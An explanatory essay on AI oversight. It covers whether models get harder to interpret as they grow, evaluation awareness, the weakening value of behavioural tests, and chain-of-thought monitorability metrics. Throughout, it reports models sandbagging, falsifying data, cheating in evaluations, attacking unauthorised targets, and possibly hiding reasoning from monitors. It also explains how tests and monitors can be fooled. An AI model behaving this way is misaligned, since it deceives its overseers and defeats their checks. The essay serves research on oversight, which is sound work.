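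Finally, nobody had reason to think AlphaZero was misleading the people learning from it, because its training rewarded it only for winning at chess. Exact tests give some protection against a dishonest teacher, since bad chess advice loses games, but the tests have weaknesses too. Aaronson sees no sign that AI has exploited Lean's remaining flaws, but he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use them to get Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Without an exact test, a model could withhold the most useful part of what it knows or teach a finance minister something false, and the minister might not find out even after the resulting policy had failed.

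## Do models become easier or harder to interpret as they grow more capable?

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero partly because Schut and colleagues found something teachable among its activations. Olah's conjecture is about how hard such searches will be in stronger models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph he liked to use, in which interpretability falls as models become more capable, then rises, then falls again.

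The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression for house prices might add a fixed amount for every square metre, and anyone can read off that amount. Middling models are much harder to interpret. Olah theorised that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only partly match the real thing. For example, a small image network might not have room for separate dog and bear detectors, and instead use a single detector for dark fur near a snout. Better models have room for the proper concepts, so the curve climbs until around human level. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

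The evidence for the rise in interpretability was that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate one from 2012. This is only one comparison, and the two networks differ in design as well as accuracy. The decline in interpretability beyond human level was a hypothesis without evidence.

The post is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. Someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person, would sit on the curve. He offered only "wild speculation", but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected useful abstractions to take more and more effort to understand on the downward slope, so a model low on that slope would be hard to interpret, but not necessarily impossible.

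In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* about a year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post and found the evidence weak. He also pointed out that the concepts a model uses can be simple but still hard to find. Human concepts are easy for people to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

### Nine image networks and 1,900 people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger image networks are easier to interpret. They took nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to one with 89 million, and picked units (single pattern detectors or neurons) at random from each. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. For example,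 someone who has worked out that a unit responds to wheels should pick a picture of a bicycle over one of a lake.

More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, where guessing would give 50%. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help either. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. People did worse overall with synthetic images generated to activate each unit than with example photographs, and they did worst on the more accurate networks.

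Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because they had mostly learned what a unit does at its extremes. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by drawing the test images from around the top and bottom 1% of a unit's responses instead of the very extremes. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance.

A defender of the conjecture could fairly reply that image classification was already near human level, where Olah expected interpretability to stop rising. The study didn't include AlexNet, so it can't show whether interpretability rose earlier. But that leaves the original pair of networks as the only evidence for a rise.

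### Three ways to be hard to interpret

A model can be hard to interpret because it has too many parts, several concepts share the same activations, or it uses concepts that people don't have. Olah's graph shows the combined effect of these causes as capability rises, while most experiments vary a model's size, meaning its number of weights. Size and capability often rise together, but a chess program that beats every person alive can be far smaller than a language model that plays chess badly.

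Larger models have more parts. Olah imagined turning a network into readable code that behaved the same way, and accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Nobody needs to hold all of it in their head, as long as they can understand any piece they look up.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons matter at once in 23 open language models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each token (a word or part of a word), the test kept the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero, to find the smallest share that kept the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Anyone tracing a single prediction would therefore have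 more neurons to examine in the larger model, however clear each one was.

A network can represent more concepts than it has activations by making the concepts share them, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has two activations and three concepts to represent. It could give car the pair (1, 0), dog (−0.5, 0.87) and cat (−0.5, −0.87), and score how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the pairs entry by entry and adding up the results. A picture of a dog then scores 1 for dog and −0.5 for car and cat. A picture of a dog with a cat adds their pairs to give (−1, 0), so dog and cat each score only 0.5. This causes little trouble if dogs and cats rarely appear together, but an observer who looks at the first activation alone sees it respond to all three concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that superposition produces neurons that respond to large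 collections of seemingly unrelated inputs.

For several years, superposition was the standard explanation for why neurons were confusing, and it fitted Olah's account of middling models quite well. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata and Olah had found the original example together, a car detector in InceptionV1 that appeared to be spread among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the car back out of those neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there.

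Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he applied later improvements in network design while keeping the size and training data the same. This weakens the comparison with AlexNet, since design alone can make that much difference. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of cars, while the large ones had several neurons for different kinds. The small versions' concepts were coarse but not confused, which contradicts Olah's explanation for the dip in the curve.

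These results are hard to reconcile with the crowd workers' scores, which were lower for newer designs than for InceptionV1. The two tests may measure different things. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the nine example images will probably include some of each, so a participant can pick the right test image without being able to say what the neuron does. Cammarata was trying to describe what each neuron does, with much better tools and months to work on it. But Cammarata wasn't judging blind, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

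Language models have apparently become much easier to interpret too. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90% of neurons in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. But both the models and the tools changed in those three years, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% can't show that more capable models are easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues also found that random autoencoders scored nearly as well for interpretability as real ones, which is another reason for caution.

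*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports Cammarata with a different kind of test. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it, and switched neurons off to check. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

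Even if superposition occurs, it needn't get worse as models get better. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running list of numbers that a language model's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. She attributes it to fitting a lot into limited space, which a big enough network doesn't need to do. Superposition should therefore increase when a model learns more without growing and decrease when it grows without learning more. A small model that matches last year's large one might have more superposition than the large one did.

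Developers can also build models to be interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports on language models with an added module of human-understandable concepts. All four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved as training compute increased a thousandfold. We can infer little about ordinary models from this result, but it is good evidence that interpretability achieved in a small model need not disappear in a large one.

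### Concepts that people don't have

Whether a model has unfamiliar concepts depends on what it can do, unlike the number of parts it has. The AlphaZero study is the clearest evidence, because the concepts it found probably came from late in the program's training, when it was strongest.

But models can have alien concepts before they reach human level. Olah remarked that even ordinary image networks have abstractions he hadn't anticipated, and that he had learned more than he needed to about telling dog breeds apart. A dog breeder might have found some of those features familiar. Networks that are no better than radiologists can also use cues in a scan that no radiologist would notice. Whether a concept is alien therefore depends on who is looking and on the task, much as capability level does.

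Independently trained models seem to end up with similar representations, which gives some reason to hope that strong models will stay familiar. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Huh and others for this convergence, but reports that the direction in a model's activations that best predicts whether a concept is present isn't the one that best changes the model's behaviour. Two models might therefore have similar directions for detecting a concept but need different ones for changing behaviour.

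Models can also converge with each other without converging with people. If two separately trained chess programs both discover a plan that no human has thought of, their representations will match each other but still be unfamiliar to us. At a lower level, Zimmermann and colleagues similarly found that networks whose classifications agreed more closely with people's were no easier to interpret.

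Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect models' concepts to drift away from human ones. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and learning their concepts helps it do that. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of the problem that way. AlphaZero learned chess entirely through reinforcement learning.

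The drift measured so far is modest. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the same features through 13 stages of training. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was gradual and largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting and the structure of step-by-step reasoning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely preserved the directions for several concepts relevant to safety, while training a model to imitate example answers moved them more.

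*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) is less reassuring. After reinforcement learning, a probe could still tell reasoning from factual recall, but the direction that separated them had turned by roughly 63 degrees (an average cosine of about 0.45). Perhaps this direction moved further because reasoning is what such training changes most. An engineer who kept using the old probe could get worse results without noticing. The risk also depends on where the probe is applied. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied how models represent a text's authorship, found that probes from before post-training still worked well on the text itself but transferred only partially at the point where the model forms its answer.

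Researchers can use these experiments to check whether old labels still fit. The experiments are much less suited to finding new concepts, because each one starts from concepts or features the researchers had already chosen. A model could keep its old representation of honesty and also learn an unfamiliar way of planning, which tracking the honesty direction wouldn't reveal.

Experts disagree about the extent and impact of non-human concepts in AI models, according to Taylor's post about *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). For that report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. Taylor recommends measuring whether concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether this makes white-box methods harder to train afterwards. AISI's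 own summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that human-interpretable internal representations are among the properties that "may not hold" as developers build further systems.

### Harder for whom?

Hubinger thought that interpretability fell at the end of Olah's curve only because the curve assumed a human overseer. He found it plausible that with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person with capable AI assistance, interpretability would keep rising or plateau at a high level.

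He is right that a concept can be alien to a person and plain to an assistant, just as a breed's features can be plain to a breeder. But the person then has to rely on the assistant's account, and whether that is enough depends on the purpose. An assistant could learn that an unfamiliar feature is usually active just before a model makes a certain kind of error, and an engineer could use that warning without understanding the feature. A chess player who wants to use an unfamiliar idea at the board has to understand it. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, goes further and infers from convergence that weaker models can interpret larger ones. That may work for concepts both models have, but the difficulty is with concepts only the stronger model has.

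The conjecture is therefore a rough guide to what happens as models go from about human level to better than people. It gives a sensible reason to expect unfamiliar concepts, and chess provides some support. It doesn't let us predict how quickly those concepts will appear or how much effort they will take to understand. Developers also shouldn't count on models near human level being unusually clear, because there is very little evidence that models become clearer as they approach that level. A general-purpose model also has no single place on the curve, since it might use strange concepts for mathematical proofs and ordinary ones for office work.

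Olah's prediction could be tested on chess programs. AISI's alignment research agenda suggests stress-testing interpretability methods on superhuman ones, and on models trained on biological data, in case future systems have alien concepts. A good experiment would compare the same chess network early and late in training, so that neither size nor design could explain any difference. Strong players would study examples of what activates each feature and then predict its response to new positions, as the crowd workers did with photographs. If they did just as well on the late features as on the early ones, that would count against Olah's predicted fall, at least in chess.

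## Why does detecting deception become urgent, and when does testing behaviour stop working?

Most uses of transparency depend on a model behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A hospital that decides when doctors should override a diagnostic system relies on the system's past record, and a grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's moves assumes they are the best it can find. If a model behaved well only under examination, the record would be misleading and the lessons unreliable. The main argument for putting deception detection first once models can deceive is that people need it before they can trust what they learn for any other purpose.

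### How good behaviour could become misleading

The argument has five steps:

1. A weak model's faults show in its behaviour, so people can find them by running enough tests.
2. A more capable model can recognise many tests.
3. It can also predict what its overseers want to see.
4. If it has an aim that the overseers would correct, it gains by hiding that aim.
5. It therefore behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, and good test results become weak evidence of good aims.

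The classifier that used snow in photos to tell wolves from huskies fits the first step because it could not behave better for the researchers than for anyone else. Since then, evaluators have seen many language models recognise tests and reason about how a grader will score their answers, though the models' predictions are sometimes wrong.

The claim that models have something to hide is more speculative. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two possible motives. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid extra scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal, or it might act more honestly than usual because it infers that its release depends on seeming safe. There is some evidence that models can reason this way when they have a goal to protect. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that GPT-5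 deliberately did badly on some tests to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. But how deceptive it was depended heavily on the goals Apollo put in its instructions. It is still unclear whether ordinary training gives models lasting goals of their own that they would protect in the same way.

Evaluators can change their tests before settling that question. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests can stay informative only if their designers allow for the possibility that a model understands its situation and reasons strategically. It recommends using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out what a given test could reveal about such a model.

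### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is ill-intentioned, meaning that it has an aim its overseers would correct if they knew about it. The model then passes a test. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{well}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{ill})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{well})}$$

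The odds that the model is ill-intentioned start at 1 to 9. If a well-intentioned model always passes the test and an ill-intentioned one passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers those odds to 1 to 45, or a probability of about 2.2%. The test is much less useful if an ill-intentioned model usually passes.

| Chance that an ill-intentioned model passes | Auditor's suspicion after one pass | Independent passes needed to bring suspicion down to 1% |
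|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 2 |
| 80% | 8.2% | 11 |
| 99% | 9.9% | 239 |

The last column is optimistic because tests are rarely independent. A model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise a slightly altered copy. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said it withheld the full results of a set of tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because it didn't trust them to show what the model would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were many variants of three scenarios, and the model had said in all three that it might be in a test.

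Honest mistakes make a pass even weaker evidence of good intentions. If a well-intentioned model fails 5% of tests through carelessness and an ill-intentioned one fails only 1%, a pass raises the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model is ill-intentioned from 10% to 10.4%.

The three rows can also represent one model getting better at recognising tests. If it misbehaves in 80% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, it passes 20% of tests when it recognises none, 80% when it recognises three quarters, and 99% when it recognises nearly all. Behavioural testing therefore loses its value gradually. Its value depends on how well the model spots tests compared with how well evaluators disguise them, and a model could be ahead of its evaluators at this while still being a worse doctor or economist than the people it works for.

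### How often models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model read the chain of thought and flag any remark about being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its predecessors.

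The figures for OpenAI's models are higher still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which tested the model in six environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage. GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In the toy calculation above, a model that recognised half of its tests would pass about 60% of them, and one pass would lower the auditor's suspicion only from 10% to about 6%.

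Training can unintentionally raise the rate at which models recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on experiments with OpenAI's models, reports that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model from the same reinforcement learning run. Some of the alignment training that the researchers gave o3 at least doubled its rate. So training meant to improve a model's behaviour can also make its good behaviour harder to interpret.

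A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken awareness in the model's activations 6.5% of the time and spoken awareness 0.8% of the time.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' internal awareness of being tested with the awareness they expressed in their answers. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could tell real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model, it scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet a judge model found no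 sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when answering the prompts that the probe rated most test-like.

The probe's success is weaker evidence of awareness than it may seem. Benchmark questions and ordinary conversations differ in style and subject, and a model can represent those differences without registering whether it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found some separation between the two even in models that had only learned to predict text. But when they pushed the activations of several models in the test-like direction, the models mentioned tests more often, so the probe had detected something connected with awareness.

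### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evaluators can study the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested by adding or removing that awareness. When researchers from Apollo and OpenAI deleted test-aware remarks from o3's reasoning and let it continue, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, simply added a sentence before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell sharply in almost every model tested this way, although most models had shown little sign of awareness without the sentence.

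A model may still be aware that it is being tested after its remarks about the test are deleted. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, which are labels in Python code, more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller model still used them 65.3 points more often. The researchers had planted this harmless habit, so the study can't show how often models acquire such habits on their own. But it suggests that the o3 experiment could understate how much awareness affected o3.

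These results support the claim that recognising a test changes how a model behaves, but the change needn't be an improvement. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly identify an alignment test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A single rate of "awareness" combines these two kinds, so an evaluator who knows only that rate can't tell whether a model's score is too good or too bad.

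### Good and bad results that are hard to read

Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several tests. In one of Apollo's environments, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days to study it.

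OpenAI's own most striking result came from a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer, which was easier to reach, in infrastructure the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs. OpenAI's system card in effect responds to part of this objection by saying that Astra's reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which a model can suspect without noticing the planted target. Still, the critic is right that the absence of attacks by Astra is less informative than it looks.

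Bad results can be just as ambiguous. The UK's AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Its tactics included inventing identities to win the trust of software developers. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would act on the real internet. However, the Claude models in the 2026 incidents told themselves they were in a simulation while attacking real companies.

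### *Loss of Oversight*

AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* covers evaluation gaming as one of a wider range of problems. Taylor and colleagues combined 25 expert interviews with a literature review and their own analysis to examine five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and the circuits that produce them, the form in which it stores memories, and training that makes it more honest. For each, they identified the properties overseers rely on, how those properties could disappear, and how developers could preserve them.

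They found more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Their central finding is that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless somebody intervenes effectively. Models' written reasoning is currently the most informative source, but existing pressures could make it less so. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are promising but not mature enough to replace it. Behavioural tests rely on models being limited in their ability to game them, and Taylor writes that gaming already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

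The report rates these problems for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means Taylor and colleagues see a 55–75% chance of a problem reaching the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. The highest severity means the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are judgements, and they don't cover substantially superhuman systems. They also concern only the detection of bad behaviour and properties, which is a fairly modest kind of oversight. The report leaves aside the harder problem of training superhuman models correctly.

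However, UK AISI's own summary of the report says that existing methods "largely work well" for today's systems. Taylor's personal view is that people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, either by reading their reasoning or because the models admit it. Models that are unaware of their own fault are much harder to catch, for instance when a rare trigger sets off the bad behaviour. The interviewed experts disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence at all, which affects how much a developer can rely on them when deciding whether to release a model.

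If Taylor is right that deliberate misbehaviour is usually detectable now, that is a reason to work on deception detection early, while researchers can still check new methods against cases they have confirmed in other ways. UK AISI also warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. The report recommends that developers measure and forecast these properties, and keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training so that they remain an independent check.

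### Is deception the right thing to worry about?

Many of the failures that evaluators see look more like recklessness than deception. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the wrong machine. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. More capable models didn't cheat more, and AISI thinks the details of training matter a lot. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

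Behavioural tests are good at finding failures like these because the model makes little effort to hide them. The failures are also serious enough to change a developer's estimate of the risk. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. A developer that looked only for hidden aims could miss failures of this kind.

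But recklessness and deception are not always easy to separate. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it represented these actions as transgressive. In AISI's study, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some of them had misunderstood the rules. This later evidence makes Taylor's remark about models admitting what they have done look somewhat optimistic. AISI still catches a great deal of cheating by having people and a monitoring model review the transcripts. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, though its count can't include cases it missed.

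### Tests that resemble ordinary work

The most practical response to evaluation gaming is to make tests more realistic. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue from there. A second model simulated the responses of files and programs. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated version and the original and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

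Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's environments but more often than Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that Astra's better behaviour was not confined to the tasks it openly recognised as tests, but it may have recognised others without saying so. The monitor also relied partly on the models' reasoning text to assign flags, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could account for some of the improvement.

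Realistic tests also constrain an ill-intentioned model. If it can't tell a test from real work, it has to behave well in most of its real work to behave well in every possible test. But it could still wait for an opportunity valuable enough to risk being caught in a test. Astra's serious flags occurred in about one in 1,600 tasks, and OpenAI could find them only because it replayed so many. A model waiting for the chance to copy its own weights to an outside server might behave well in all 54,218 tasks, because none of them would offer that chance.

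## How long can overseers rely on a model's written reasoning?

A model that misbehaves only when it has a good opportunity must still identify the opportunity and decide what to do with it. If it does this reasoning in words, an overseer can read them. Developers therefore often use one language model to monitor another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. The monitor reviews an agent's actions and the written reasoning in which the agent plans them, and flags anything suspicious for software to block or a person to investigate.

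Reading models' written reasoning has caught a lot of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, notes that models exploiting a flaw in a task have often first written things like "Let's hack". How long overseers can keep catching misbehaviour this way depends largely on why models write such things down.

### Needing to write and tending to write

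According to the position paper, a model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or because it tends to do so even when it doesn't need to.

Models need to write out some of their reasoning because of the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces one token at a time, and for each token, information passes through the layers in order. A late layer's result can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input, so the text holds intermediate results, like the carried digits in long multiplication.

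Suppose a model has four layers, each able to do one step of a calculation with twelve steps, where every step needs the result of the one before. The model does four steps, writes down the result, reads it, does four more, writes again and finishes. An observer sees where the calculation stood after steps four and eight. A model with twelve such layers could go straight to the answer, and so could a four-layer model that ran its layers three times before each token, a design known as a looped transformer. The observer would then see only the answer. (Real layers do many things in parallel, and nobody can count their steps this neatly.)

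People also have to understand what the model writes. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, but the position paper argues that models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing. The paper uses the term "externalized reasoning property" to mean that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand that chain of thought by default.

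Reasoning that a model writes only out of habit is less dependable than reasoning it needs to write, since the model can stop writing it without losing any ability. A transcript doesn't show which kind it contains. A model that writes "Let's hack" may have needed to plan the hack in words, or may have narrated it out of habit. The position paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much the success of monitoring written reasoning depends on each kind.

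Overseers can count on seeing the reasoning behind a harmful act only if the model needs to write it out, and that reasoning may be much simpler than the task as a whole. An agent that spends three days on a software project has to write a great deal, but deciding to skip a safety check takes very little thought, so the text could omit that decision. According to the position paper, many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself to another computer unnoticed, will probably require extended reasoning, but the paper leaves open whether all of them will.

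Another reason to expect candour for now is that developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding the final result, so the chain of thought can contain things that training discourages in the answer. According to the position paper, this could change if developers reward the reasoning text for looking good. Training that rewards only the answer can also affect the text, because the same weights produce both. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could make the text drift away from readable English, and new architectures could let models reason without writing.

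### Measuring monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the measurement OpenAI uses to find out whether any of this is happening. It tests whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. The monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing or because it can't understand the information that is there.

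This standard is less demanding than faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text would then be an incomplete account of the calculation, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 could still follow the work.

OpenAI's metric is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

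TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of good runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the bad runs and 10 of the good ones, the score is TPR × TNR = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a newer model mentions its cheating half as often, so that the monitor flags only 40 of the bad runs, the score falls to 0.36. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for this score, because if a model cheats in one run out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

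The researchers also need to know what happened in each run. In some tests the output shows this, for instance when an agent has secretly completed a forbidden side task. Other tests are about how a model reached its answer. In a third group, called intervention tests, researchers change one thing about a problem and check whether the model behaves differently.

For example, a model might get a maths problem 30 times as it stands and 30 times with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If it gives that wrong answer in 3 of the plain runs and 18 of the hinted ones, the hint raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.6. Guan and colleagues call the difference, here 0.5, the total effect:

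$$TE=p_1-p_0$$

About 3 of the 18 wrong answers would probably have occurred anyway, so the hint accounts for roughly 15 of them. The metric adjusts for this by using the ratio of the total effect to $p_1$, here five-sixths, because it would be unfair to penalize a monitor for not finding the hint's influence in answers the hint didn't affect.

Small samples can show an effect by chance. If a hint does nothing, about half of the measured effects will still be above zero, and the monitor will seem to miss an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues therefore use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether a problem qualifies, and the other 12 to compute its score. To qualify, the effect must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. A rise from 2 wrong answers in 18 to 11 in 18 passes easily, but a rise from 2 to 4 doesn't.

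This correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. On a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. Many of the wrong answers at that stage were apparently ordinary mistakes, so there was no sandbagging for the written reasoning to reveal. A falling score can therefore mean that a model has begun to leave things out of its reasoning, or that it has stopped the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

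Comparisons of this kind can also expose underperformance that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Suppose researchers give a model 100 pairs of equally hard programming tasks, where one task in each pair would help people oversee AI and the other wouldn't. The model solves 70 of the ordinary tasks and 50 of the oversight tasks. In two of the failures, it writes in its reasoning that it is holding back. Someone who read only the reasoning would find those two cases, a tenth of the 20-task gap. But if the oversight tasks were harder in some way that nobody noticed, a model that wasn't holding back would show a gap too.

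Having a language model grade the text directly takes less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the text's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores are easy to track from one model to the next. But a model could write a clear and complete derivation of its answer while leaving out why it chose that answer, so high scores don't rule out a hidden motive.

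### What happened in 2026

In March, OpenAI published fairly encouraging results from tests of controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain. Leading models were surprisingly bad at this, which suggested that they might also be bad at keeping incriminating thoughts out of the text. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell quickly with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning.

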